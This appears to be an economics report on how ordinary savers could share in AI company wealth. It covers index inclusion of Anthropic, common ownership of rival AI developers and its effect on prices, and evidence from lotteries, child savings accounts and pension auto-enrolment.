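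Funds and other products with more than $800 billion track the Nasdaq-100. Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026) cites an estimate that they will buy about $6 billion of Anthropic shares. Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026) cites a JPMorgan forecast of more than $12 billion. Either purchase would give these funds less than 1% of the company. Someone with $10,000 in such a fund would hold between $75 and $150 of Anthropic shares.

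Parekh objects that the rule forces savers to buy at whatever the price is, before the company has any record as a listed business. Traders can also buy first and sell to the funds at a higher price, and Business Standard published the likely dates two days before Anthropic listed. But the likely damage is small. If the rush pushed the price up by 5% and the increase then vanished, the funds would lose between $300 million and $600 million, less than 0.1% of their assets. Waiting a year, as S&P 500 funds must, could cost savers more than that if the company does well, or save them more if it does badly.

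### What wealthy people earn in private markets

Anthropic is a single, unusually successful company. *Private Capital Markets and Inequality* (Gocmen, Martínez-Toledano and Mittal, 2026) covers young American companies in general, combining records of startup investments with data on income and wealth. The share of early-stage funding that came from wealthy individuals rose from 2% in 2004 to 6% in 2022. By the end of 2022 these investments were worth $327 billion, almost double what the same money would have earned in any major American share index.

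They then recalculated the wealth of the richest 0.5% of Americans as if that group had put the money into the Nasdaq-100 instead. The group's share of national wealth would have grown 26% less between 2010 and 2022. The 26% is a fraction of the increase in the share, so if the share had risen by four percentage points, about one of those points would have come from the extra returns.

Gocmen and colleagues also test whether rich investors' money helps companies stay private. They study an expansion of a federal tax break for people who invest in small companies, which gave wealthy people a reason to invest more. The extra investment made startups 5.6% more likely to stay private. It also raised returns for existing investors, which encouraged them to put in more. The researchers call this a self-reinforcing loop, because more private money keeps companies off the stock market for longer,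 and ordinary savers miss more of the growth.

Startup valuations are less reliable than share prices, because they usually come from the latest funding round and shareholders can't easily sell at those prices. The study also ends in 2022, when many of these valuations may still have reflected the previous year's boom. But it counts only what wealthy individuals invested in startups, not the stakes of founders and staff, which were much larger at Anthropic. The total effect of private ownership on inequality is therefore probably bigger than the paper's estimate.

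### Were early investors just paid for taking risks?

Early investors in Anthropic could have lost everything. Dina reports that Bessemer warned of this in an April 2024 memo. Faisal reports that Notable Capital, a venture firm, put about 10% of the American part of its fund into the March 2025 round, when Anthropic was well behind OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a strong model. Notable had never invested at such a high valuation in its 25-year history. PitchBook's analysis, written before the listing, found that Anthropic's business had yet to generate any cash overall.

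An investment that either returns 15 times the money or loses all of it breaks even on average if its chance of success is one in 15, or about 7%. An investor who gave Anthropic a 7% chance in March 2025 would have thought the price fair, while one who gave it a 30% chance would have seen a bargain that most people weren't allowed to buy. Anthropic's success alone doesn't show which estimate was closer to the truth.

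Averages across many startups are better evidence, because they include the failures. Gocmen and colleagues found that wealthy investors did well on average, and that the same people tended to get the best returns year after year, which luck alone wouldn't produce. They attribute this to skill, although being invited into the best deals would produce much the same pattern. Some of the extra return probably compensates investors for risk, since a portfolio of startups can lose far more than a portfolio of large listed companies.

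Opening private markets to everyone would therefore not give ordinary people the returns that the richest investors get. Someone who picks a few startups will probably lose money on most of them, and the most promising companies can choose whose money they take. A pension fund would face much less risk. If it split 5% of its money evenly among 100 private companies and half of them failed completely, it would lose only 2.5% of its money, and its members could still own a little of the next Anthropic before it listed.

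## Common ownership: what competition studies find

A pension fund that owns a little of every AI developer stands to lose from fierce competition between them. When one developer takes customers from another, the fund gains on one holding and loses on the other, but when they all charge more, it gains on every holding. Economists have argued for more than a decade over whether common ownership, in which the same investors hold large stakes in competing companies, raises prices. If it does, spreading AI shares through big funds could cost most people more as customers than it earns them as owners.

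### How much a company counts its rival's profit

Suppose developer A could earn $10 million more by cutting its prices, but the cut would cost developer B $15 million. An investor who owns only A would want the cut, while one who owns 5% of both companies would gain $500,000 on A and lose $750,000 on B, so they would prefer that A leave its prices alone.

A's managers therefore face shareholders who want different things. The profit weight is the value they put on a dollar of B's profit, compared with a dollar of A's, if they balance those wishes. At zero they ignore B's profit, and at one they act as if the two companies had merged. Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson (2019), in *Common Ownership in America*, calculate it from two facts about each of A's shareholders, which are the shareholder's stake in each company's profits and the shareholder's influence over A:

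profit weight of A on B = sum of (influence over A × stake in B) ÷ sum of (influence over A × stake in A)

Nobody can observe influence directly, so most studies assume that it matches the size of the stake. Here is an invented list of holders for two AI companies:

| Holder | Stake in A | Stake in B |
|---|---|---|
| A's founder | 15% | 0% |
| B's founder | 0% | 15% |
| First index fund manager | 10% | 10% |
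| Second index fund manager | 5% | 5% |
| Cloud computing company | 10% | 10% |
| Thousands of small savers | 60% | 60% |

The small savers can be ignored because each one's stake is tiny, and the product of two tiny stakes is almost zero. The top of the fraction is 10 × 10 + 5 × 5 + 10 × 10 = 225. The bottom is the same sum plus 15 × 15 for A's founder, or 450. A's profit weight on B is therefore 0.5, although the shared investors own only a quarter of each company.

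Without the founders, the weight would be one. This happens whenever a group of investors holds equal stakes in both companies and everyone else's holdings are tiny, however little the group owns in total. The formula can even give a weight above one, which would mean that A's managers want to shift profits to B. It implies that more than a tenth of S&P 500 companies were shifting profits to others in 2017, which Backus and colleagues consider implausible. They conclude that economists don't yet understand how owners influence managers.

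A's profit weight depends heavily on who holds the votes. If A's founder held shares with 50.1% of the votes, as Anthropic's founders do, and the other votes were split in proportion to the other shares, the weight would fall from 0.5 to about 0.15. If a majority holder decides alone, it would be zero.

### What weaker competition costs users

In the standard Cournot model of two rivals, each company decides how much to sell, and the price depends on the total. This fits AI fairly well, since developers commit to data centres years ahead and then sell whatever the machines can produce.

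Let the price be a − bQ, where Q is total output, and let each unit cost c to make. Company 1 sells q₁ and company 2 sells q₂. Company 1 picks q₁ to get the largest value of its own profit plus k times its rival's, where k is the profit weight:

(a − bQ − c)q₁ + k(a − bQ − c)q₂

The best choice satisfies a − c − 2bq₁ − (1 + k)bq₂ = 0. Since the companies are identical, they sell the same amount, and total output is:

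Q = 2(a − c) ÷ (b(3 + k))

A higher k means less output and a higher price. The companies' combined profit is 2(a − c)²(1 + k) ÷ (b(3 + k)²), and the users' gain (consumer surplus) is 2(a − c)² ÷ (b(3 + k)²). The two are equal when k is zero, so both start at $1 trillion a year in the table.

| Profit weight (k) | Output, compared with k = 0 | Profit | Users' gain | Users' loss for each extra $1 of profit |
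|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | $1,000 billion | $1,000 billion | – |
| 0.25 | 92% | $1,065 billion | $852 billion | $2.27 |
| 0.5 | 86% | $1,102 billion | $735 billion | $2.60 |
| 1 | 75% | $1,125 billion | $563 billion | $3.50 |

At a weight of 0.5, owners gain $102 billion and users lose $265 billion. Part of the users' loss goes to the owners through higher prices. The rest disappears because some people stop buying something they valued at more than it cost to make.

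### Who would come out ahead

People are often both owners and users. A group receives extra profit in proportion to its share of the stock and bears the users' loss roughly in proportion to its share of the spending. It therefore gains from the move to 0.5 only if its share of the stock is more than 2.6 times its share of the spending.

The Federal Reserve's figures for the shares households hold outside workplace pensions show how demanding that is. The last column gives the most a group's households could spend on AI, compared with the average American household, and still come out ahead.

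| Wealth group | Share of household stock | Largest share of spending at which the group gains | Spending per household, as a multiple of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 50.2% | 19.3% | 19 |
| Next 9% | 37.1% | 14.3% | 1.6 |
| Next 40% | 11.6% | 4.5% | 0.11 |
| Bottom half | 1.1% | 0.4% | 0.01 |

The richest 1% would gain unless they spent 19 times as much on AI as the average household. The next 9% would roughly break even. Everyone else would lose unless they hardly used AI. A household in the bottom half that spent half the average would lose about $980 a year and get back $17 through its shares.

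Gans, Leigh, Schmalz and Triggs (2019) compared American shareholding with consumption in *Inequality and Market Concentration, When Shareholding Is More Skewed Than Consumption*. In 2016 the top fifth consumed about as much as the bottom 60% but owned 13 times as much stock. Even so, the top fifth might not gain from market concentration as a group. If it owned 90% of the stock and did 40% of the spending, its share of stock would be 2.25 times its share of spending, which is too low for it to gain. The winners would be a smaller group at the very top.

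The 2.6 comes from a model with two companies and a straight-line demand curve. With three equal companies it falls to 1.9, and the next 9% of households could spend up to 2.1 times the average and still gain, but the remaining 90% would lose as before. Foreign ownership lowers the spending limits. American households directly receive only about 54 cents of each dollar that listed American shares gain, so if all the users were American, the limits in the table would roughly halve.

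### Airline fares

The best-known evidence that common ownership raises prices comes from *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, a study of American air routes by Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2018). Drafts had circulated since 2014, according to Tecu's *"Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership" at Seven Years* (2021).

Antitrust agencies usually measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage of the market and adding up the results. Two airlines with half a route each score 5,000. A modified version also multiplies the market shares of each pair of rivals by the weight each company gives the other's profits, and adds the results to the score. If that weight is 0.5 in both directions, the two airlines score another 2,500. When Azar and colleagues studied the airline industry, American agencies presumed that a merger was likely to increase market power if it added more than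 200 points in an already concentrated market. The study found that common ownership had added ten times that amount.

They then followed each route over time and found that ticket prices tended to rise where the modified index rose. They estimated that fares on the average route were 3% to 7% higher than they would have been with separate owners. Because investors might buy into airlines just as fares are about to increase, the researchers ran a second test that used only the ownership changes caused by BlackRock's 2009 takeover of Barclays' fund management business, which had little to do with air fares. The link with prices remained.

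Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022) re-examined the same evidence in *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry*. Their main objection is that the modified index combines ownership with market shares, so it can move with fares even when ownership stays the same. For example, a new conference centre that brings business travellers to a city may raise fares and change how passengers are divided between airlines. They found that the correlation between the index and fares came from market shares, not ownership.

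In reply, Azar, Schmalz and Tecu argued that the critics had relied on an invalid placebo test. Such a test repeats the analysis without the suspected cause to see whether the correlation remains. They said that a valid version, which properly separates ownership from market shares, shows that ownership changes do predict fares, and that their original estimates were too low.

Both sides accept that market shares and prices affect each other, which is a good reason not to rely on the 3% to 7% figure. Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson (2020) also point out, in *Theory and Measurement of Common Ownership*, that a regression of prices on the modified index can show a positive or negative effect even where common ownership has none, if companies don't compete in the way the index assumes.

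### Profit weights since 1980, and a test on cereal

Backus and colleagues used profit weights instead of the index in *Common Ownership in America*. They calculated the weights for every pair of companies in the S&P 500 from 1980 to 2017, using the holdings that large investors must report to the SEC. The average weight rose from just over 0.2 to almost 0.7.

The average weight rose mainly because investors of all kinds had come to hold similar portfolios, close to the whole market. The three big index fund managers mattered less. The average had already reached 0.5 by 1999, when the three owned only about 6% of a typical company, compared with 21% in 2017. When the researchers recalculated the 2017 average as if BlackRock and Vanguard had each split in two, it fell only from about 0.7 to 0.62.

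These weights show what companies would do if they acted on their shareholders' combined interests. If companies had done so, prices should have risen. Backus and colleagues simulated an industry with eight equal companies and found that the rise in profit weights would have pushed prices from 1.21 times cost to 1.56 times cost. Other economists had estimated a similar rise across American companies, from 1.21 to 1.61. But a large part of the estimated increase came in the 1980s, while the simulated one came mostly after 2010, so common ownership can't explain most of the estimated increase.

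The effect was also weaker when just one of the eight simulated companies had an owner with no stake in the others. The industry's profits then rose by about 70% instead of more than tripling.

The same economists, Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson, then tested an actual market in *Common Ownership and Competition in the Ready-To-Eat Cereal Industry* (2021). They chose breakfast cereal because four companies had about 85% of sales and their owners differed. For example, a charitable foundation with few other investments owned a large part of Kellogg's, and the Post brand changed hands several times.

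They first used shop scanner data from 2007 to 2017 to estimate how shoppers respond to prices. They then calculated what each cereal must have cost to make if its maker pursued only its own profit, and what it must have cost if the maker also counted its rivals' profits. Under the wrong theory, the calculated costs should move with things unrelated to costs, such as the features of rival cereals. The theory that each company pursued only its own profit fitted better. The data also ruled out 30% or more of the common-ownership incentive reaching prices, but not a smaller effect.

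For the two AI companies above, 30% of a profit weight of 0.5 is 0.15. In the Cournot example, users would then lose 9% of their gain instead of 27%, and profits would rise by 4%. If AI developers behave like cereal makers, the harm is at most this large and could be zero.

Florian Ederer, an economist who has found evidence on the other side, praised the study at a conference in 2021. He said in his slides that it settled where common ownership "does not matter", which leaves open whether it matters in other industries.

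### Managers' pay

Critics of the theory often ask how an airline's pricing staff would know, or care, that the company's investors also own other airlines. In *Common Ownership, Competition, and Top Management Incentives*, Antón, Ederer and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation that doesn't require anyone to know this.

A chief executive whose wealth depends heavily on the company's results has a strong reason to cut costs. Lower costs lead to lower prices, which take customers from rivals. An investor who owns only that company wants this, but one who also owns the rivals wants it less and may accept a pay package that rewards results less generously. The executive then works less hard to cut costs, and prices stay higher without any instruction from the owners.

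American data fit the prediction about pay. Antón and colleagues found that a chief executive's wealth was 10.5% less sensitive to the company's performance at the 75th percentile of common ownership than at the 25th. An executive who would otherwise have gained $1 million from a good year would gain about $895,000.

To test whether common ownership makes executives' pay less sensitive to results, the researchers looked at what happened when a competitor joined the S&P 500. Index funds then had to buy the competitor's shares, so companies already in the index shared more owners with it, even though their own shareholders hadn't changed. Over the following years, pay for those companies' executives became less sensitive to results. The researchers found no such change before the competitor joined.

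If common ownership makes companies less efficient, the harm appears as higher costs and ordinary margins. The cereal test could miss this harm because it checks for unusually large margins over cost. But the pay study's evidence is about executives, and the link from their pay to customer prices comes from the researchers' model.

Managers at AI developers have unusually strong incentives to beat their rivals. Anthropic's founders and staff, for example, hold hundreds of billions of dollars in its shares and options.

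### The coal lawsuit

A related case is now before the American courts. Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street in November 2024, alleging that the three used their stakes in competing coal companies to push those companies to produce less, according to the Climate Litigation Database's entry on *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc.* The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department supported the states' argument, ESG Dive reports.

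In August 2025 federal judge Jeremy Kernodle let most of the claims go ahead. American law has an exemption for people who buy shares purely as an investment, but he found that the managers didn't qualify for it at this stage. He cited their membership in climate groups, their public promises and their votes against coal company directors.

In June, before that ruling, the managers' lawyers told the court there was no evidence that the three had coordinated their investment decisions or told any coal producer to cut output, according to Insurance Journal (2026). They also said that coal output had risen in the years the lawsuit covers.

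Vanguard settled in February 2026 without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to pay $29.5 million and, for five years, not to try to influence companies by threatening to sell their shares. BlackRock and State Street are still contesting the case, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Vanguard Settles on ESG* (2026). In March they asked the judge to dismiss the claims based on electricity buyers, arguing that these buyers are too far removed from coal, Law360 reports.

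The case is a poor test of the economists' theory because the states allege active pressure, whereas under the theory ownership alone may be enough to reduce competition. Vanguard's promise to stay passive would not affect the pay mechanism, since that mechanism already assumes passive owners.

### Rival AI developers with the same owners

Many investors own shares in several AI developers. Anyone with an S&P 500 fund has a stake in Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. The venture firm Lightspeed, the Qatar Investment Authority and Abu Dhabi's MGX all own shares in Anthropic, and xAI named all three as investors when it announced its December 2024 funding round.

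Common owners have limited influence because someone else controls most of the leading developers. Founders hold most of the votes at Alphabet, Meta and Anthropic, Elon Musk controls xAI through SpaceX, and a non-profit foundation appoints OpenAI's board. Backus and colleagues excluded companies such as Alphabet and Facebook from their calculations for this reason, so their average of 0.7 doesn't apply to those companies. Microsoft and Amazon, which have ordinary shares, are more like the companies in the study.

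Stakes that one technology company holds in another are a more direct concern. Google, which makes the Gemini models, owned about 13% of Anthropic's issued shares at the listing. When a customer leaves Gemini for Claude, Google gets back about 13 cents of each dollar of profit that Anthropic earns from that customer. Google's managers don't need votes at Anthropic to take that into account when they price Gemini.

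If Google and Anthropic were the only two sellers in the Cournot example, and Google gave Anthropic's profit a weight of 0.134 while Anthropic gave Google's profit none, Google would sell 9% less and Anthropic 5% more. Total output would fall by about 2%, and users would lose about 5% of their gain. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI was about twice as large as Google's in Anthropic in late 2025. These effects are smaller in reality because there are more than two developers. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, which American funds don't own, can also hold prices down.

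Cloud and chip companies also sell to the AI developers they invest in. Nvidia, for example, owns shares in both Anthropic and xAI and earns money when either buys its chips. Such a supplier gains from a race to build bigger systems, so common ownership could make rivals spend more instead of less.

In the January 2025 report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, FTC staff examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the deals gave the cloud companies rights to a share of revenue and access to sensitive technical and business information. The deals also required the developers to spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reviewed the same three partnerships and did not open a full merger investigation into any of them. It concluded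 that Google had no material influence over Anthropic, and that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but didn't control it. The CMA's findings concern control of the developer, so they don't settle whether Google competes less hard against a company it partly owns.

### A public fund that owns half of every developer

If a government created a public fund and each AI company gave it new shares equal to half the company, every other holder's stake in the invented example would halve. The fund would add 50 × 50 = 2,500 to both the numerator and the denominator of A's profit weight on B, raising it from 0.5 to 2,556 ÷ 2,613, or about 0.98. The two companies would have almost the same incentives as a monopoly.

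If the fund's shares carried no votes, it would have no influence and would drop out of both sums, so the weight would return to 0.5. Backus and colleagues did a similar calculation for real companies. When they assumed that managers ignored BlackRock and Vanguard, the average weight for 2017 fell from about 0.7 to 0.46. They warn, though, that large owners who take no part in running companies also stop monitoring bad managers.

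Non-voting shares don't remove every risk. A government that receives half of all AI profits has less reason to prosecute the companies for overcharging, and it can still influence them through regulation and contracts.

The profit weight also treats the fund as an investor that cares only about its portfolio, but the citizens who own the fund use AI too. In the Cournot example, raising the weight from 0.5 to 0.98 increases profits by about 2% and cuts the users' gain by about 23%. Users lose roughly seven times what owners gain, and the fund would receive only half of the owners' gain. A fund that voted in the interests of its citizens as a whole would therefore favor lower prices, while one whose managers earned bonuses for high returns would favor higher prices.

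A small country with a large fund could be an exception. Norway's oil fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, while Norway produces less than half a percent of the world's output. If Norway's share of AI spending is similar to its share of output, its citizens' share of the companies is more than three times their share of the companies' sales. That ratio is above 2.6, so Norwegians could gain from weaker competition at the expense of users elsewhere.

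### When shared owners could help

Shared ownership of rivals can also encourage useful research. Suppose a project costs developer A $100 million, brings A $70 million and brings B $80 million, because B can copy the results. If A's managers counted only A's profit, they would reject the project. With a profit weight of 0.5, they also count half of B's $80 million, which raises the total to $110 million, so they approve it. *Overlapping Ownership, R&D Spillovers, and Antitrust Policy* (López and Vives, 2019) finds more generally that overlapping ownership increases both research and output if rivals can copy enough of each other's work. The case for it is much weaker if the aim is to benefit consumers rather than society as a whole.

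The same incentive discourages other research. Suppose a project costs $100 million and earns A $150 million, of which $120 million comes out of B's profits. A goes ahead if it gives B's profits no weight. At a weight of 0.5, A subtracts half of B's loss and values the project at only $90 million, so it drops it. Users might have wanted the project, since firms often take customers from rivals by building something better.

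Weaker competition may not reduce output. *Characteristics Design* (2026), a theoretical paper, finds that companies with common owners may make their products more different from each other. That lets them charge more but can also give them a reason to produce more, so the overall effect on users is unclear.

Investors who own the whole market also own the companies that buy AI. When a bank or hospital chain pays more for AI, it earns less, so an index fund loses on those shares part of what it gains on AI developers. This matters more for AI than for a consumer product like breakfast cereal, because so many businesses buy AI.

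Safety is another case where owners might want less rivalry. Suppose three more months of testing would cost A $100 million in profit, $80 million of which would go to B, and would save A $70 million in expected losses from accidents. A's managers would skip the tests if they counted only A's profit. If they gave B's profit a weight of 0.5, they would run the tests, because B's gain would offset $40 million of the cost and leave $60 million. Broad owners would also care about accidents that hurt other companies they own shares in, while a founder whose fortune is in one developer has less reason to.

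The coal lawsuit makes this harder to act on. Investors who jointly pressed AI developers to slow down would be asking competitors to hold back output, which is what the states accuse the asset managers of doing. The judge counted the managers' shared moral concern about climate change as one sign that they may have had an agreement, and investors who share a concern about AI safety could face the same argument.

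## What people do when given money or shares: experiments and lotteries

Surveys of who owns shares can't show what would happen if a government handed out money or shares, because owners and non-owners also differ in schooling, confidence and much else. In a lottery, chance alone picks the winners, so any later gap between winners and losers comes from the prize.

People miss out on a stock market boom for at least three reasons: they have too little money to invest, they have the money but don't buy shares, or they sell their shares before most of the gain arrives. Among the poorest quarter of euro area adults, more than half of those who didn't invest said they lacked the money. If they are right, a large enough cheque should turn most of them into shareholders.

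### Swedish lottery winners

Briggs, Cesarini and colleagues (2021), in *Windfall gains and stock market participation*, matched players in three Swedish lotteries to official records of what each household owned from 1999 to 2007. They compared only people with the same chance of winning, such as those who held the same number of tickets in the same monthly draw. The prizes totaled more than $500 million after tax.

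Among households that owned no shares or mutual funds before the draw, each $150,000 of winnings raised the chance of owning some by 12 percentage points. The effect appeared within the year and seems to have lasted. Households that already owned shares showed no clear change. The next table shows the effect by prize size, compared with people who won less than $1,500.

| Prize | Increase in share ownership among households that had none |
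|---|---|
| $1,500 to $15,000 | 1.4 points |
| $15,000 to $150,000 | 8.2 points |
| $150,000 to $300,000 | 17.7 points |
| Over $300,000 | 39.9 points |

Most people who won more than $300,000 still bought no shares. If the 44% of American families without shares behaved like the Swedish winners, giving each of them $150,000 would cost about $8.9 trillion and raise the proportion of families who own shares from 56% to about 61%.

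The effect on share ownership also depended on how the prize was paid, and was close to zero for the 476 winners who received monthly instalments over 10 to 25 years. The estimate is rough because the group is so small, but it suggests that a monthly basic income funded by AI taxes would create few new shareholders.

Existing investors don't shift towards shares after a windfall either. Briggs, Cesarini and colleagues found in *Financial Windfalls, Portfolio Allocations, and Risk Preferences* that winning $100,000 lowered the proportion of a household's portfolio in risky assets by five percentage points.

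These results probably apply well beyond lottery players, because 66% of the players owned shares or funds before the draw, compared with 63% of similar Swedes. But the average winner was about 56, and younger people with trading apps might respond more. AI shares also get far more publicity than the typical mutual fund did in 2005. The records leave out shares inside pensions, so some people counted as non-owners may have had a small stake they hadn't chosen.

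### Why theory predicted more

In textbook models, everyone with savings should hold at least a few shares, because shares have earned more than bank deposits over long periods. Economists usually explain why some people own none by pointing to a fixed cost, such as the time it takes to learn about investing and open an account. If shares earn four percentage points more than a deposit, someone with $500 gains only $20 a year by switching, which may not be worth the time. Someone with $150,000 gains $6,000, so if this explanation is right, a large lottery win should lead nearly everyone to buy shares.

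Briggs and colleagues built a model of this kind and fitted it to what households did before the lottery. It implied an entry cost of about $3,200 and predicted that winning $150,000 would raise ownership among non-owners by 31 percentage points. The estimate for actual winners was about 10 points, which differs from the 12 above because the researchers set up this comparison slightly differently. To make the model fit the winners, they had to raise the entry cost to about $31,000, or 70% of a year's income, which is more than any real fee or paperwork costs.

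The researchers then looked for other explanations. Bank balances rose by only a fifth of the prize by the end of the year and then fell, so winners weren't keeping most of the money in the bank. Many bought bonds. Paying off debt and buying property took up less than 8% of the winnings. Fear of losses didn't explain much either, because few winners put much into the products Swedish banks sold with protection against a market fall.

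Pessimism about shares explained more of the gap between the predicted and observed effects. In a 2016 survey of lottery winners, the average respondent expected Swedish shares to return 5.9% over the next year, against a historical average of 8.5%, and almost one in five expected a loss. When the researchers gave the people in their model these beliefs, the predicted effect fell from 31 points to about 20, which closed half the gap. The difference by education is consistent with this explanation, as the observed effect was 22 points in households with a degree and 11 in the rest.

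Each $150,000 won raised share ownership by 14 percentage points after a year of rising prices, but by only 5 after a year of falling ones. If an AI boom drew in ordinary savers the same way, many would buy after prices had already risen. The survey respondents expected the Swedish market as a whole to return less over the next year than its past average, but savers who stay out after a boom because they think AI shares are overpriced may be right.

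### Indian shares allotted by lottery

A government could hand out shares directly, so that people wouldn't have to decide to buy them. Some evidence on what people would then do comes from India, where companies that list on the stock exchange must reserve 30% or 35% of their offering for small investors. When there aren't enough shares to give every small investor who applies the minimum lot, a lottery decides who gets one. Winners pay the issue price, while losers get their money back and can buy the same shares on the exchange once trading starts.

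Anagol, Balasubramaniam and Ramadorai (2017), in *Endowment Effects in the Field*, followed 1.5 million applicants in lotteries for newly listed shares. At the end of the month after listing, 62.4% of winners and 1% of losers held the shares. After six months the figures were 46.6% and 1.6%, and after two years the gap was still about 35 percentage points. The lasting gap is surprising because both groups had wanted the shares and had the money for them. Economists call this an endowment effect, which means that people value something more once they own it.

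Inattention can't fully explain the gap between winners and losers, which was still about 30 points among investors who made more than 30 trades a month. Winners were also more likely to buy extra shares in the company than losers were to buy any. The gap was smaller among experienced investors, but it remained. After a month, winners who had received shares in more than 30 earlier offerings still held 27% of what they had won, while losers with the same experience held the equivalent of 7%.

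People who receive shares at the start are much more likely to own them later, which is a strong argument for giving the public AI shares instead of the chance to buy them. But more than half of the winners sold within six months. That exact rate wouldn't apply to a national giveaway, because the winners had brokerage accounts and had applied for the shares, some presumably for a quick profit. People with unpaid bills might sell faster, and people who have never used a broker might keep their shares for years because they don't know how to sell.

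Price changes also affect whether new owners keep investing. *The Effects of Experience on Investor Behavior* (Anagol, Balasubramaniam and Ramadorai, 2015), an earlier study of 57 of these lotteries, found that winners whose shares rose were more likely to apply for later offerings, with stronger effects in small accounts. *Learning from Noise* (Anagol, Balasubramaniam and Ramadorai, 2020) found that winners whose shares fell traded less in other companies' shares than lottery losers did. A giveaway of AI shares shortly before a crash could therefore put some new owners off investing, even though they would have learned nothing from their bad luck about whether investing is a good idea.

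### Oklahoma's accounts for newborns

The longest American experiment is SEED for Oklahoma Kids (SEED OK), which began in 2007. Researchers picked 7,328 babies at random and asked their parents or carers to take part. The parents or carers of 2,704 agreed, and the researchers randomly assigned 1,358 of these children to receive an account and 1,346 to a comparison group (Huang, Sherraden and colleagues, 2024, *Child Development Accounts and the SEED for Oklahoma Kids Experiment*).

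The state treasurer opened an account for each child in the first group and deposited $1,000, which went into a mix of shares, bonds and safer funds. The state owns the account and sends the money only to colleges and training schools. Families could also open accounts of their own. Until 2011, those on lower incomes could get a matching deposit of up to $250 a year, according to the State of Oklahoma's *SEED OK Frequently Asked Questions*. In 2019 half of the children with accounts received another $200, and disadvantaged children in that half got $400 more.

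By the end of 2021, when the children were about 14, all of those in the first group had money in the state's college savings plan, compared with 4.4% of the others. Their savings, including their parents' accounts, averaged $4,373, which was 3.4 times the comparison group's average of about $1,290, according to Clancy, Beverly and colleagues (2022), in *Financial Facts*. The state's original $1,000 deposit had grown by roughly 6% a year to about $2,300, which accounts for around three quarters of the difference.

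The account did encourage some parents to save. By then, 19% had opened one of their own, against 4% in the comparison group. But most families saved little. In the trial's early years, parents' own saving averaged only $47 per child, against $13 in the comparison group, according to *Do Child Development Accounts Promote Account Holding, Saving, and Asset Accumulation*. Without the programme, the savers were mostly well off. Children from high-income households made up 13% of the state's children and 52% of those with savings in the plan.

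By the end of 2024 the average had reached $5,025, still nearly three times the comparison group's (Huang, Sherraden and colleagues 2026, *Wealth Building and Child Development*). Payments began in 2025, and *Early postsecondary use of assets in SEED OK* (Huang, Clancy and colleagues 2026) gives the first findings on them. *Oklahoma Gave Babies $1,000 In 529 Plans* (Farrington 2026) reports that 150 young people had used about $2,330 each, and that those from poorer families were as likely to use the money as others.

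Random assignment makes the effect on savings convincing, although only 37% of the families invited took part. The trial is weak evidence on whether people would choose to invest, because the treasurer made the choice for them, and even weaker evidence on early selling, because nobody could sell. It does show that the result depends mostly on the size of the deposit. If a child's $2,300 had all been in AI companies that doubled in value, the gain would have been about two weeks' pay for a household on $60,000. The federal children's accounts that opened in 2026 start with the same $1,000.

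### Automatic enrolment and the money that leaks out

Most workers who own shares do so through a pension, and many employers now enrol new staff automatically unless they opt out. This raises participation a great deal at first, but the effect shrinks over time, partly because workers who aren't enrolled automatically often sign up later. In a chart from NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*, about a quarter of workers hired before automatic enrolment were in the plan after one month, and about 80% were after 20 months.

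In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) measured the long-run effect of automatic enrolment and automatic yearly increases in contributions at nine American companies that introduced one or both. They compared 62,430 people who joined in the year after the change with 55,937 who joined in the year before. Earlier studies had mostly followed workers who stayed with one employer, but Choi and colleagues also included those who left. They calculated the constant saving rate that would have produced the same final balance.

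The new policies appeared to raise saving by 2.6% of income under the older method, but by only 0.6% under the full calculation. Many workers outside the automatic plans had raised their own contributions over time, and only 40% of workers accepted the first automatic increase. Some workers left their jobs before they had earned the right to keep their employer's contributions. Workers who left took out 42% of their balances as cash, and employers could close accounts under $1,000 and send the owner a cheque.

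For someone who earns $50,000 a year, 0.6% of pay is $300 and 2.6% is $1,300. Saved each year for 30 years at a 5% return, those amounts grow to about $20,000 and $86,000. If 16% of the account is in AI companies, as in a typical Vanguard plan, automatic enrolment adds about $3,200 of AI shares over that time instead of nearly $14,000.

The 42% is much higher than Vanguard's figure, that only 3% of leavers' money left the retirement system, probably because the two describe different people. Choi and colleagues followed new staff for up to five years, and in some companies nine in ten of them had left by then, mostly with small balances. Vanguard's figure is a share of dollars, so it mainly reflects long-serving workers with large accounts. The study of new staff is more relevant to the question of who would miss an AI boom.

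The sample is only nine companies, which made these changes between 2005 and 2011. When the researchers assumed that workers accepted automatic increases as often as they do in Vanguard's plans, the combined effect of enrolment and increases rose only from 0.8% to 1.1% of income. Choi and colleagues also cite an estimate that new unsecured debt offsets about a fifth of the extra pension saving.

Even so, automatic enrolment helps the people who save least. Choukhmane's *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* (2025) found that most of the average gain had faded after three years, but that inequality in savings was significantly lower. According to *Automatic enrollment and job market turnover*, automatically enrolled workers cash out more often when they leave a job but still end up with more than they would have had otherwise. In a simulation in EBRI's *New Research Study Finds Auto-Enrollment,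 Auto-Escalation, Auto-Portability Can Substantially Reduce Likelihood* (2025), the benefits were much larger if accounts also followed workers from job to job.

Choukhmane can explain workers' behaviour with a cost of about $250 for changing their pension choice, while the Swedish model needed an entry cost of $31,000. The models differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that workers fail to join a pension mostly because of hassle, which a default easily removes. People who have cash and still avoid shares seem to have a deeper objection that money alone doesn't overcome.

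### Which barriers each route removes

The answers in this table combine the experiments with how each arrangement works.

| Arrangement | Too little money | Has money but doesn't buy | Sells early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to buy shares on the open market | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Cash payment | Removed if the payment is large | Mostly remains | Remains |
| Free shares that people can sell | Eased by the value of the shares | Removed | Remains for about half |
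| Automatic enrolment in a pension | Remains, since the saving comes out of wages | Mostly removed | Remains when people change jobs |
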